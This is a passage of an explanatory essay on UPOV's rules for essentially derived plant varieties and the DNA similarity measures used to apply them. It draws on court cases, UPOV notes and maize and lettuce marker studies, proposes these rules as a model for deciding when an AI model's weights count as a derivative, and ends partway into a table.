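# Essentially derived plant varieties and genetic similarity cutoffs as a model for testing whether an AI model is a derivative

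## Why plant law has a rule on derived varieties, and the question it raises for AI models

A person who breeds a new plant variety, or discovers and develops one, can obtain plant breeders' rights, a form of intellectual property that gives them the exclusive right to multiply and sell the variety for a fixed term. The common rules are in a 1961 convention administered by the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, after its French name), an intergovernmental organisation. UPOV's members last revised the convention in 1991, when they extended the right to essentially derived varieties (EDVs), which differ clearly from a protected variety but come predominantly from it and keep its essential characteristics. The seed industry has set DNA similarity cutoffs for several crops to help decide which varieties are EDVs, and the Chinese government has done so since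 July 2026. A government that restricts the export or possession of an AI model faces a comparable problem, because developers routinely make new models out of old ones.

### Varieties, breeders' rights and the breeder's exemption

A variety is a narrower grouping than a species. UPOV (2024) describes it as a precisely defined group of plants that breeders select from within a species and that share a set of characteristics. Apples are a species; Golden Delicious is a variety. In the High Court's *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), an English judgment about mandarins, Mr Justice Mellor set out what a variety must be to qualify for a right:

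- distinct, meaning clearly distinguishable in at least one precisely describable characteristic from every variety already commonly known;
- uniform, so that its plants are sufficiently alike in the characteristics that examiners look at;
- stable, so that those characteristics survive repeated propagation;
- new, meaning that the breeder has not been selling it for more than a year in the country concerned, or for more than four years elsewhere (six for trees and vines).

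Nothing in the list concerns merit. A variety need not yield more or taste better than the existing ones to earn protection.

Others then need the holder's consent to produce or multiply the propagating material (seed, cuttings, buds for grafting), prepare it for propagation, offer it, sell it, export it, import it or stock it for those purposes. In some circumstances the right also covers the harvest. It does not cover private and non-commercial acts, experiments, or the breeding of other varieties. UPOV lists the freedom to breed, known as the breeder's exemption, among the compulsory exceptions, so member states must grant it.

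Under the exemption, a rival may buy seed of a protected variety, cross it with something else, select among the offspring and own the result. UPOV (2004) explained that under the 1978 version of the convention, a breeder did not need authorisation to use a protected variety as a source of variation or to market the resulting varieties. Authorisation was required only if commercial production of the new variety required repeated use of the protected one, as when seed growers must cross the same parent lines each season to produce a hybrid.

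The law is this generous because breeders depend on one another's plants. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020), in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?*, point out that all breeding begins with existing living plants, so breeders without free access to one another's varieties would have very few to work from. Mellor accepted a similar point in the High Court, that every new variety descends to a greater or lesser degree from an earlier one, which sets breeders' rights apart from other intellectual property. By contrast, the European Patent Convention has no breeder's exemption, so a breeder who wants to work with patented genetic material needs the patent owner's permission unless national law provides otherwise. Euroseeds (2025), the European seed trade association, counted at least 10 EU member states whose patent laws had such an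 exemption by January 2025.

### Genotype, phenotype and the ways of making a new variety

A plant's genotype is its complete genetic makeup. Its phenotype is the observable characteristics that result from the expression of its genes, such as height, flower colour or disease resistance. At UPOV's *Seminar on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013), Hedwich Teunissen of Naktuinbouw, the Dutch inspection service for horticulture, warned that a change in the genotype does not always show in the plant and that plants with identical genotypes do not always look identical. Examiners who test distinctness look mainly at the phenotype. Breeders who suspect copying increasingly check the genotype as well, using DNA markers, which are places in the genome where varieties differ and which a laboratory can read. If two varieties match at nearly all of a few hundred well-spread markers, they very probably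 match across most of the genome, so the laboratory does not have to read all of it. Crops long bred from a narrow stock need more markers because their varieties already have so much in common.

How much of an older variety's genome a new one keeps depends on the breeding method. In normal crossing, the breeder crosses two or more different parents, raises a large and varied population of offspring, and selects over several generations. With two parents, each contributes half of the first generation's genome. The line the breeder keeps may have more of one parent's genome than the other's, but it will usually have a substantial share of both.

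In backcrossing, a breeder crosses the offspring with one of the original parents, the favoured parent, and repeats this with each new generation. The aim is usually to move a single useful trait from a donor plant into an otherwise satisfactory variety. Each round halves the donor's remaining share, so after n backcrosses the favoured parent accounts on average for 1 − (1/2)^(n+1) of the genome: three quarters after one backcross, seven eighths after two, and about 98 per cent after five. Breeders who use markers to pick the offspring closest to the favoured parent get there sooner. There is no generation at which a new mixture clearly becomes the old variety with one trait added, which is a large part of why the seed trade sought cutoffs.

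The question hardly arises with mutation, because there is only one parent. A mutation is a change in a plant's DNA. It may occur spontaneously, as when one branch of a tree bears fruit of a different colour and a grower takes cuttings from it, or a breeder may induce it with radiation or chemicals. Krieger and colleagues cite a database of more than 3,200 varieties produced by mutagenesis, including orange-fleshed grapefruit. The older form of genetic engineering inserts a gene from elsewhere. Gene editing changes the plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and Krieger and colleagues note that the change is sometimes so small that the product is practically indistinguishable from a natural mutant. In all these cases, the new variety keeps nearly the whole genome of the plant it came from.

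### The gap before 1991

Asda, the supermarket chain that was a defendant in the mandarin case, gave the High Court an invented example of what the older law allowed. A breeder spends years and a great deal of money developing an unusually crisp and juicy apple, obtains a right in it, and sells the young trees at a premium. A second breeder then introduces a small mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. The spot doesn't matter to buyers, but it appears on every tree and persists through propagation. The new variety is therefore distinct, uniform and stable, so the second breeder can obtain a right in it and sell it in competition with the original. Before 1991, the second breeder owed the first nothing. The same was true of a grower who had merely noticed a mutant branch and propagated it.

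The leaf spot example exaggerates practices that were real. For the 2013 UPOV seminar, Joël Guiard, who chaired UPOV's Technical Committee, reviewed the preparatory meetings and found several complaints. Breeders of ornamental plants objected to rivals who selected mutants of their varieties, and in maize, breeders saw others use repeated backcrosses to make minor changes. From the early 1980s, genetic engineers could insert a single gene into a finished variety and protect the result independently, although it contained the entire genome of the original. If the gene was patented, the new variety could also fall within the patent's claims, which gave the patent owner rights over it while the breeder of the original variety had none. Meanwhile, the distance between protected varieties was shrinking in at least some species. Examiners had begun to establish distinctness by applying statistical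 tests to differences that were not necessarily visible, and the characteristics they examined generally had no connection with a variety's value.

Krieger and colleagues attribute most of the pressure for reform to breeders of ornamental and fruit plants, who can spend up to 20 years crossing and selecting plants to produce a new variety. Krieger is secretary general of CIOPORA, the association that represents those breeders, and the paper reflects its interests. Guiard, who had no such tie, gives a broader list of causes, but it also includes mutants and inserted genes.

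Delegates discussed making the distinctness test stricter by counting only "important characteristics". They dropped the idea because the importance of a characteristic depends on how the plant is used and can change over time. Instead, they kept the conditions for granting a breeder's right and broadened the scope of the first breeder's right.

### What the 1991 Act changed

They still had to decide how strong the enlarged right should be. A 1989 draft, which UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013) reproduces, contained alternatives. One let the first breeder forbid the exploitation of a derived variety, and another gave the breeder only a claim to fair payment. A compromise between them allowed a veto in ordinary cases but only payment where the derived variety was a substantial improvement. The diplomatic conference in Geneva in March 1991 chose the veto, with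 no exception for substantial improvements.

The final rule restricts commercial exploitation but not breeding. The second breeder in the apple example may still mutate the protected tree and grow the result without permission. But that breeder now needs the first breeder's consent to sell the new trees, and can expect to pay for it.

The second breeder may still hold a right of his own. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) says that an office deciding whether to grant protection does not consider derivation, so an EDV that is new, distinct, uniform and stable qualifies like any other variety. A nursery that wants to multiply the spotted-leaf apple then needs consent from both breeders. When the first right expires, the second breeder's consent is enough, and if nobody ever protected the original apple, its breeder has no say. This fits the distinction that the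 International Seed Federation, the industry's world body, drew in a 2003 position, reprinted in UPOV's *Article 14(5) of the 1991 Act* (2007), between derivation, a permanent fact about a variety's history, and dependency, a legal consequence that exists only while the original is protected.

Breeders disagree about whether the change narrowed their exemption. The Federation held that it did not, whereas Krieger and colleagues say the rule limits the exemption for sale but not for access. The wording of the two Acts favours Krieger and colleagues. The 1978 exemption expressly covered both breeding and marketing, and in 1991 the member states removed part of the exemption for marketing. Breeders also disagree about the rule's purpose. The Federation welcomed it as a defence against plagiarism. Krieger and colleagues reply that a true copy is not distinct, and so already infringes the original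 right without the EDV rule, which in their view exists to pay the breeder of the underlying plant. This disagreement is partly about the word "plagiarism", since the spotted-leaf apple is plagiarism in the everyday sense but legally a separate variety. In a talk, UPOV's Vice Secretary-General, Peter Button, named a further aim besides effective protection, which was cooperation between breeders and the developers of technologies such as genetic modification (Button, 2021). The owner of a useful gene and the owner of a good variety each have something the other needs, and under the rule neither can simply bypass the other.

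The problem has grown since 1991. UPOV noted in its summary of a later seminar that newer breeding techniques let breeders produce derived varieties faster and at lower cost, which gives them more reason to do so.

### The question for AI models

Francis Gurry, then Secretary-General of UPOV, opened the 2013 seminar by comparing derived varieties with derivative works in copyright, where he said the question of when a work becomes a derivative is pervasive. The same question arises for AI models. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights a little at a time until the outputs improve on some measure. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing,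 and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run or change the model. A state that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading therefore has reason to restrict the transfer or possession of weights.

Developers make new models from old ones in several ways. In fine-tuning, they take an existing model, the base model, and train its weights further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The new model has a single parent, like a mutant plant, and most of its weights typically change only slightly. In merging, they combine the weights of several models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them, so weights of 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.25. A plant cross works differently because offspring inherit particular versions of genes from their parents, whereas an averaged weight may match neither parent's. In distillation, developers train a new model to reproduce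 an existing model's outputs. The new model can differ in size and design and share none of the old model's weights, yet it may acquire much of the same ability. The closest comparison in horticulture is perhaps a breeder who studies a rival's apple and tries to breed a similar one from other trees, but the comparison is imperfect because the distiller has to run the original model, or obtain its outputs, repeatedly.

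If a control on weights covered only one exact file, it would leave the same gap that plant law had before 1991. Someone could change a single weight and hold a different file with the same abilities, as with the spotted-leaf apple. A control that covered every model with any connection to the original would be too broad. It would include models whose developers had trained them, perhaps unknowingly, on some internet text that the controlled model had written. The drafters of a control must therefore say which later models it covers. A similarity cutoff is one possible way to do this, and a few existing AI rules already apply numeric limits to modified models. But plant law and controls on weights have different purposes, which may matter more than the technical details. A breeder's right is private property, and a breeder who overlooks an EDV usually loses royalties. With controlled weights,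 a later payment would not recover the copy, and the holder of a derivative may have tried hard to disguise it.

Breeders, UPOV and the courts needed a legal definition of derivation before they could ask how to measure similarity, and a measure before anyone could propose a cutoff for lettuce or maize. Then they had to decide what happens when a variety crosses the cutoff, and defend that decision in court. An authority that wanted a similarity cutoff for AI models would have to go through the same steps, using lineage tests (statistical tests of whether one model came from another) instead of DNA markers. At best, it would then know that one model descends from another, but the similarity figure would not show whether the descendant is dangerous.

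## What counts as essentially derived in law

Article 14(5)(b) of the 1991 Act contains the definition of an EDV. A variety is essentially derived from an older one, called the initial variety, if it meets three conditions:

- (i) it is "predominantly derived" from the initial variety, directly or through another predominantly derived variety, "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" that the initial variety's genotype produces;
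- (ii) it is "clearly distinguishable" from that variety; and
- (iii) it conforms to the initial variety in those characteristics, apart from "the differences which result from the act of derivation".

Paragraph (i) sets one requirement about ancestry and another about characteristics. Paragraph (ii) is the ordinary distinctness test, which a mere copy fails. Article 14(5)(c) lists ways to obtain an EDV: backcrossing, genetic engineering, and selecting a natural or induced mutant, a tissue-culture variant, or a variant plant within the initial variety.

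The Act binds states, not breeders. Krieger and colleagues point out that a breeder's claim rests on the national or EU law that grants the right, and that these laws are often worded differently from the Act. They counted 65 UPOV members with an EDV rule in 2020. The United States had none in its Plant Patent Act, which American breeders of fruit and ornamentals mostly use. UPOV's Council also adopts explanatory notes on how to read the article. These are not binding either, but they are the closest thing to an agreed interpretation. The Council reversed an important part of them in October 2023.

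### Predominant derivation

Under UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), a variety is predominantly derived if it keeps more of the initial variety's genome than it would after normal crossing and selection with different parents. The same paragraph also requires the variety to keep almost the whole genome, which is a stricter standard. After one backcross, a line keeps on average three quarters of the genome, which is more than normal crossing would usually leave but hardly counts as almost the whole. The threshold must therefore be above three quarters, but UPOV does not specify it.

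Varieties with a single parent, such as mutants, genetically modified plants and gene-edited plants, are in UPOV's words "per se predominantly derived" from the variety that the breeder altered, so nobody has to measure their genetic similarity to it. Varieties with two or more parents may also qualify if the breeder selectively kept one parent's genome, for example by repeated backcrossing. UPOV mentions numbers only for this second group, and says only that crop-specific similarity thresholds "might be defined".

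This limits how far the plant cutoffs can be applied to AI models. A fine-tuned model also has one parent, so by the same reasoning it would count as predominantly derived however much the further training had changed its weights. A similarity figure would be useful only as evidence of parentage, when the developer denied or concealed it. A merged model is a closer parallel to the plant cutoffs, because someone must decide whether one parent predominates.

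UPOV also warns that high similarity alone does not show that one variety came from another. Two lines from the same cross may be very similar even though neither is the other's parent. Breeders who select independently from a common stock for the same maturity, height or suitability for machine harvesting may also arrive at similar plants, which UPOV calls convergent breeding. Predominant derivation depends on how a variety was actually bred, so similarity is only evidence of it. Breeders have to allow for these cases when they choose a cutoff.

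### Essential characteristics

Essential characteristics are those fundamental to the variety as a whole. Under UPOV's 2023 definition, they contribute to the variety's principal features, performance or value for use, and matter to someone who produces, sells, buys or uses the plant or its products. They may concern the plant's form, physiology, biochemistry, field performance, or industrial qualities such as its oil. They need not be among the characteristics examiners use to test distinctness.

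UPOV adds that essential characteristics may change over time. For example, browning after slicing may have mattered little in apples until factories began selling them sliced. The delegates who prepared the 1991 Act had kept "important characteristics" out of the distinctness test partly because importance can change, but they put essential characteristics into the definition of an EDV, where the same difficulty arises.

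### "Retain" and "conform"

A protected pink rose might produce a red mutant. Colour is probably the most important characteristic of a cut rose, and the mutant has not retained the pink, so on a strict reading of paragraph (i) it is not an EDV. Under paragraph (iii), however, differences that result from the act of derivation do not count. The mutation caused the change of colour, so the mutant conforms to the pink rose and is an EDV.

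Neither reading fits the whole text. If an EDV must keep every essential characteristic, the exception in paragraph (iii) has nothing to apply to. If the exception covers essential characteristics too, the words about retention in paragraph (i) add little. On an intermediate reading, the new variety must keep the initial variety's essential characteristics as a group, though one or another may change. This gives both phrases some effect, but leaves room for argument in each case about how much change is too much. In the mandarin case, the High Court had to decide what "retain" means.

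Krieger and colleagues regard the two paragraphs as inconsistent and would follow paragraph (iii). They argue that colour mutants were one of the main reasons for having an EDV rule, so a reading that excludes them defeats the rule's purpose. They also object to counting differences, because one treatment may change many of the characteristics that examiners record while leaving the genome almost intact. For example, breeders can induce a plant to double its sets of chromosomes, which tends to enlarge all its organs. Breeders who develop a mutant also choose the mother variety for its good qualities and will normally keep most of them.

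The drafting history gives this reading some support. The delegates would hardly have debated an exception for substantial improvements if they had thought that a substantially improved variety could not be an EDV. But the treaty does include the words about retention, and Krieger and colleagues' reading gives them almost no effect.

### From "one or very few" differences to no upper limit

UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2017) adopted the narrow reading. An EDV had to keep virtually the whole genotype of the initial variety, and the differences resulting from derivation "should be one or very few". UPOV inferred this from the examples in Article 14(5)(c), but the inference is weak because one of those examples, induced mutation, can change a good deal. Even a variety with a single difference had to meet the rest of the definition, so a mutant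 that no longer retained the initial variety's essential characteristics might fall outside it.

UPOV takes nearly the opposite position in its 2023 notes. It now holds that paragraph (iii) sets no upper limit on the number of differences, and that the differences may include essential characteristics. According to Krieger and colleagues, a 1992 UPOV document had already stated that paragraph (iii) contained no limit.

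Breeders' organisations pressed for the change. Seed World's *Adoption of the new Explanatory Notes on EDVs by the UPOV Council* (2023) names seven that took part in the four-year revision, including the International Seed Federation, CIOPORA, Euroseeds and CropLife International. Krieger, CIOPORA's secretary general, had warned in *Why horticultural breeders need UPOV to reopen its Explanatory Notes on EDV* that a narrow understanding of EDVs might gradually eradicate breeders' rights. The organisations also wanted to restore a balance between breeders and the owners of patents on gene-edited traits.

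The fullest account of the negotiations up to 2021 is the *Summary of the negotiations in the Working Group on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2021), written by an opponent, APBREBES, a network of civil society groups that follows UPOV. According to APBREBES, members and observers had submitted 65 issues and proposals, but the working group invited only the breeders' organisations to present theirs, then asked UPOV's staff to write a draft based on those presentations. UPOV's *Preliminary Draft Text for the Revision of the Explanatory Notes* (2021) confirms that the group asked for the draft in February 2021. The United States, Canada and the EU's plant variety office supported the breeders.

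Spain's objection was the most detailed, and it appears beside the disputed passages in UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2021), a marked-up draft. Spain noted that paragraph (iii) does not mention differences in essential characteristics, and it considered the new reading inconsistent with paragraph (i). It wanted offices and courts to assess each variety on its facts. It argued that the rules would otherwise favour crossing and penalise genomic techniques, even when these gave a plant a valuable characteristic that no existing variety had. Inari, a biotechnology company, made a similar complaint and asked UPOV to give varieties from new techniques the full scope of a breeder's right.

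A variety can be a great improvement and still be almost entirely someone else's plant. The industry is therefore consistent when it praises gene editing as innovative in public and tells UPOV that gene-edited varieties are always derived, though APBREBES thought this odd. Spain's point about incentives is harder to answer. A breeder who edits a protected variety needs the first breeder's consent to sell the result, but a breeder who gets the same trait by crossing does not, even if the edited plant is better.

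The Council's final text does not go as far as the draft of September 2021. In the draft, UPOV excluded all the differences in a single-parent variety from consideration and stated that exclusive use of the listed methods would typically produce an EDV. Metzger (2021), in a talk for a German intellectual property association, read the proposed exclusion to mean that any variety from the new techniques would be an EDV per se if it had one parent. UPOV left both the exclusion and the statement about exclusive use out of the 2023 notes. Under those notes, a single-parent variety is predominantly derived per se, but this does not expressly make it an EDV. The notes also repeat that paragraph (i) requires the variety to retain the initial variety's essential characteristics, so Spain's textual argument remains open.

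According to HortiDaily's *Breeders welcome the adoption of the new Explanatory Notes*, breeders described the revision as a clarification but also asked UPOV's members to adapt their national laws to it. The Dutch board for plant varieties (Raad voor plantenrassen) was more direct, telling breeders in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that the initial variety's "umbrella" of protection had grown.

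### Chains of derivation

Suppose Breeder 1 holds the right in variety A, Breeder 2 makes variety B, an EDV of A, and Breeder 3 then makes variety C from B. If C still meets the definition when compared with A, it is also an EDV of A, even if Breeder 3 never handled a plant of A. Breeder 3 needs Breeder 1's consent to sell C, but not Breeder 2's. Breeder 2 can hold a right in B, but under Article 14(5)(a) that right does not extend to varieties derived from B, because B is itself an EDV.

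Krieger and colleagues explain that the aim was to avoid pyramids of dependency, in which each new breeder would owe something to everyone earlier in the line. The rule also reflects a judgement that the breeder who created a new combination of genes by crossing and selection deserves the extended right. B does not take A's place when A's protection ends, so Breeder 3 can then sell C without permission from either of the other breeders.

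The Act mentions one intermediate variety, but UPOV applies the rule to chains of any length. If ten breeders in succession, starting from A, each kept 98 per cent of the preceding variety's genome and altered different parts of it, the last variety would share about 82 per cent of its genome with A (0.98 to the tenth power). UPOV accepts that several acts of derivation may together change many characteristics, but it doesn't specify how much accumulated change would stop the last variety from counting as essentially derived. An ordinary cross ends the chain because the resulting variety is no longer predominantly derived from either parent, and that variety can become an initial variety itself.

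### The European and Australian versions

The EU's legislators avoided the conflict between "retain" and "conform" by leaving out the retention requirement. Article 13(6) of the European Community's *Council Regulation No. 2100/94* (1994) requires predominant derivation, distinctness, and that the new variety "conforms essentially to the initial variety" apart from the differences due to derivation. Because "essentially" here describes the conformity, the EU test covers all the characteristics that result from the genotype and requires them to match broadly, whereas the UPOV test covers only the essential characteristics. Krieger and colleagues, who list seven European countries with the same definition in their own laws, conclude that it puts the focus on genetic conformity. That goes a little beyond the wording, which still concerns characteristics that the plant expresses.

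Australia defines EDVs more narrowly. Under the Plant Breeder's Rights Act 1994, a variety is not an EDV if it differs from the initial variety in any important, rather than cosmetic, feature. By this test, the apple with a spot on each leaf is an EDV, but the red rose and an apple edited not to brown probably are not. Krieger and colleagues object that the test deprives the original breeder of income from the most valuable derivatives and comes close to restoring the law of 1978. Its merit is that it leaves the developer of a useful change free to sell the result, as Spain and Inari wanted.

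Michael Kock, in *Essentially Derived Varieties in View of New Breeding Technologies* (2021), also proposed that whether a new variety counts as essentially derived should depend on the value of the change. As Smith, an agronomist at Iowa State University, describes the proposal in *The Future of Essentially Derived Variety (EDV) Status* (2021), a variety with a change that adds value would automatically fall outside the EDV rule, while one with only an insubstantial change would be plagiaristic and therefore an EDV. Smith objects that the developer of any valuable trait could again use another breeder's variety without paying, and he expects endless disputes over which traits add value.

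These disputes are hard to avoid in any version that relies on essential characteristics, because UPOV defines those characteristics partly by their contribution to value. But they would matter more under Kock's proposal, because the outcome would depend entirely on them. The proposal is also more generous to the second breeder than the compromise delegates rejected in 1991, which would still have paid the first breeder. Smith would rather keep the present concept if breeders can agree, crop by crop, on cutoffs and on what "essential" means. His alternative is to abolish it and delay other breeders' free access to new varieties.

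### Three barley lines

An invented example shows how the requirements work together. A breeder holds the right to a barley variety that yields and malts well but is susceptible to mildew, a fungal disease. Three rivals each use it to produce a resistant line. One irradiates its seed and selects a resistant mutant. Another crosses it with a resistant wild barley, then backcrosses five times to the protected variety, keeping the resistant offspring each time. The third crosses it with an unrelated, resistant commercial variety and selects the best line from a large population.

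| Requirement | Irradiated mutant | Line from five backcrosses | Line from an ordinary cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predominantly derived | Yes, because it has one parent | Very probably, with about 98 per cent of the genome on average | No, with roughly half the genome |
| Retains the essential characteristics | Yes, unless susceptibility to mildew is one of them | Yes, with the same proviso | Perhaps, but this cannot make it an EDV |
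| Clearly distinguishable | Yes, by its resistance | Yes, by its resistance | Yes, probably in several characteristics |
| Conforms, apart from differences due to derivation | Yes, because the mutation caused the difference | Yes, because the resistance came in through the backcrossing | No, unless the two plants happen to match |
| Result under the 2023 notes | EDV | EDV, if it passes any cutoff for barley | Independent variety |

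The mutant's status depends on the country. Resistance to a serious disease is an important feature, so in Australia the mutant's breeder could probably sell it without permission. Krieger and colleagues thought that a variety given a new resistance would not be an EDV under UPOV's 2017 notes either. In the EU, the mutant is very likely an EDV. If the radiation had also spoiled the malting quality, the breeder would have had a stronger defence under the 2017 notes, and even under the 2023 notes could argue that the plant had lost too much of what made the original worth protecting.

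The line from the ordinary cross stays independent even if it malts as well as the protected barley and looks much like it. Its breeder may have to produce breeding records to prove that he made such a cross. Whether the backcrossed line is essentially derived depends on how much of the protected barley's genome it kept. After five backcrosses there is little doubt that it is, but after two, plants keep seven eighths of that genome on average, and individual plants vary widely. Neither the Act nor the notes gives a cutoff, and nobody could apply one without first deciding how to compare two barleys' DNA.

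## Measuring how similar two varieties are

To compare two varieties, a laboratory extracts DNA from each, reads the same set of markers in both and counts how many match. The resulting similarity figure depends partly on the plants, but also on the kind, number and position of the markers, the formula used to calculate it, and the bag of seed that supplied the DNA.

### What SSR, AFLP and SNP markers show

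A simple sequence repeat (SSR) is a stretch of DNA where a short motif, often only two letters long, repeats many times in a row. Varieties differ in the number of repeats. The laboratory copies the stretch using primers, short pieces of DNA that bind on either side of it, and measures the length of the copies. One SSR can have many versions, called alleles, and the measurement also shows whether a plant has two different ones. *Identification of essentially derived varieties in maize (Zea mays L.)* (Heckenberger, 2004) found 437 alleles at 100 SSRs, with one to nine at each.

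SSRs can mislead in several ways. A mutation where a primer binds may stop the copying, so the marker gives no result. Copying can also produce extra fragments two letters too short, which software may count as a second allele. And two varieties may have fragments of the same length that they did not inherit from a common ancestor.

For amplified fragment length polymorphisms (AFLPs), the laboratory cuts the whole genome with enzymes, copies some of the pieces and separates them by length, producing a ladder of bands that are each present or absent. A single reaction yields dozens of bands, so AFLPs are cheap per data point. Heckenberger obtained 988 bands from 20 combinations of primers, although he knew the position of only 605. But a band looks the same whether a plant has one copy of the fragment or two, so AFLPs miss much of the variation within a variety. A missing band is also ambiguous,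 because different mutations can remove it.

A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position where varieties differ by one letter of DNA. The SNPs in common use have only two alleles, so a match at one SNP is weaker evidence of kinship than a match at one SSR. Laboratories compensate by testing many SNPs, and one chip can read tens of thousands. They also record each SNP as a letter, rather than as a length like an SSR, and *Development of maizeSNP3072, a high-throughput compatible SNP array* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2015) lists easier comparison and pooling of data among the advantages over SSRs. The main risk is ascertainment bias, which comes from how a chip's designers choose their SNPs. If they look for positions where two well-known lines differ, the chip will exaggerate the distance between those lines and may miss variation elsewhere.

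### Four formulas for one pair of plants

Suppose a laboratory scores ten AFLP bands in two pure-breeding varieties, writing 1 for a band that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected EDV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

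Let a be the number of bands that both varieties have (here 6), b the number that only the initial variety has (1), c the number that only the suspected EDV has (1), and d the number that neither has (2). Geneticists have several ways of turning these counts into a similarity:

| Measure | Formula | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 12/14 = 0.86 |
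| Simple matching | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Rogers | 1 − Rogers' distance | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |

Jaccard and Dice both ignore bands that neither variety has, but Dice gives shared bands double weight. Simple matching counts shared absence as agreement, so its result depends on which other varieties are in the study. If two varieties agree on eight of ten bands and the laboratory adds ten bands that occur only in a third variety, their simple matching score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while their Jaccard and Dice scores stay the same. Heckenberger used Jaccard for AFLPs and Dice for SSRs.

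Rogers' distance compares allele frequencies. For m markers, it is

(1/m) Σ √[½ Σ (p − q)²]

where p and q are the frequencies of an allele in the two varieties, the inner sum runs over the alleles at one marker, and the outer sum runs over the markers. If both varieties breed true, a marker adds 1 to the outer sum when they differ and 0 when they match, so the distance is simply the share of markers that differ. A marker adds 0.5 if one variety is pure and half the alleles in the other are of a different type. In the example, presence and absence serve as the two alleles.

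A modified Rogers' distance, √[(1/2m) Σ Σ (p − q)²], takes the square root after averaging. For pure lines, it equals the square root of the share of markers that differ. In the example, the distance becomes 0.45 and the similarity 0.55. The International Seed Federation's guidelines for maize disputes (ISF, 2014) describe its study in terms of the modified distance but state the 91 per cent cutoff in terms of Rogers' distance. Two lines that differ at 9 per cent of markers are 91 per cent similar by Rogers' distance but only 70 per cent similar by the modified one. A companion paper, ISF's *Identification of SNP Markers to Aid Assessment of Essential Derivation in Maize* (2014), calculates similarity as 1 minus Rogers' distance, which confirms that the cutoff refers to that distance.

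A similarity cutoff has no definite meaning unless its coefficient is named. Jaccard and Dice use the same three counts, so each can be converted to the other. If J is the Jaccard value and D the Dice value, J = D / (2 − D) and D = 2J / (1 + J). A Dice similarity of 0.90 is therefore a Jaccard similarity of 0.82. The upper and lower SSR cutoffs for maize are also 0.90 and 0.82, so a pair of lines could sit at the upper cutoff by Dice and the lower by Jaccard. For lettuce, ISF (2013) gave a cutoff of Jaccard 0.96, which equals Dice 0.98. A laboratory that calculated Dice and compared it with 0.96 would flag pairs whose Jaccard similarity was only 0.92. Simple matching can't be converted to either coefficient in this way, because it also depends on d.

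### Sampling error

A marker set is a sample of the genome, and a different set would give a somewhat different answer. If S is the share of markers that match and n the number of independent markers, the standard error is √[S(1 − S)/n]. Heckenberger used the same formula, written for distances. At a similarity of 0.90, it gives:

| Independent markers | Standard error | Approximate 95 per cent range |
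|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.025 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 240 | 0.019 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 3,072 | 0.005 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

Halving the error takes four times as many markers. With 150 markers, a laboratory can easily tell a close relative from an unrelated variety, but it cannot reliably determine whether a pair is above or below a cutoff that is within a few points of the measured similarity. ISF's slides list the 37 most similar pairs of varieties within one lettuce type, and for 32 of them the margin of error includes the cutoff of 0.96.

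The formula assumes that markers are independent, but markers close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. If a line inherits a long segment from another parent, all the markers on that segment may differ at once. Suppose that 3,072 markers fell into blocks of ten that always matched or differed together. The sample would then contain only about 307 independent observations, and the standard error at 0.90 would be 0.017 rather than 0.005.

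Genetic differences between related varieties do cluster in parts of the genome. In *Application of maize 6H-60K chip in identification of maize essentially derived varieties*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two closely related maize lines at 61,214 SNPs and found 829 differences, a similarity of 98.7 per cent. Of those differences, 56.7 per cent lay in one region of chromosome 5 that is 39 million letters long, less than 2 per cent of the maize genome. The measured similarity would have been about 99.4 per cent with no markers in that region, and much lower with markers concentrated there.

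Even spacing reduces this problem because each marker then represents a similar length of chromosome. In *Standards for Helping to Determine EDV Status in Maize (Zea mays L.)*, Nelson, Jones and colleagues (2010) compared SNPs chosen for even coverage and for how well they separated lines with the same number of SNPs picked at random. Distances varied less with the chosen SNPs, and the advantage grew as the sets became smaller. Heckenberger's SSRs were more evenly spread than randomly placed markers would be, but his AFLPs were clustered, so some regions were counted several times.

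Using more markers makes the comparison of two plants more exact, but it does not remove the variation that arises in breeding. Tian and colleagues also produced 893 lines from a single cross between two parents that were 90.1 per cent similar. The lines' similarity to one parent ranged from 88.0 to 97.0 per cent. All 893 had the same pedigree, so even a perfect measurement of similarity would not have shown how the breeder made a given line.

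### The maize recalibration

The maize industry had set its cutoffs of 82 and 90 per cent using SSR studies of known relatives and computer simulations, but by about 2010 maize laboratories were replacing SSRs with SNPs. Between 2010 and 2013, experts from the American Seed Trade Association and its French counterpart, the Union Française des Semenciers, worked out the equivalent cutoffs for SNPs.

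*Study on Essential Derivation in Maize* (Rousselle, Jones and colleagues, 2015) covered 58 inbred lines representing American and European maize, plus 34 pairs of closely related lines belonging to seed companies. The added pairs mattered because most pairs in a general collection are far too distantly related for anyone to suspect derivation. The researchers genotyped all the lines with a public chip of about 50,000 SNPs and kept 26,874 after removing those with poor data or a risk of ascertainment bias. The biased SNPs mainly distinguished B73 from Mo17, two founders of modern maize breeding.

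The experts then looked for a smaller set that would give the same distances. An algorithm chose 1,536 SNPs for even spacing along the physical map, which measures distance in letters of DNA, and another 1,536 for even spacing along the genetic map, which measures how often inheritance separates two places. Together they made 3,072. ISF reported how far the distances from sets of different sizes deviated from those of the full set:

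| Marker set | Correlation with the full SNP set | Standard deviation |
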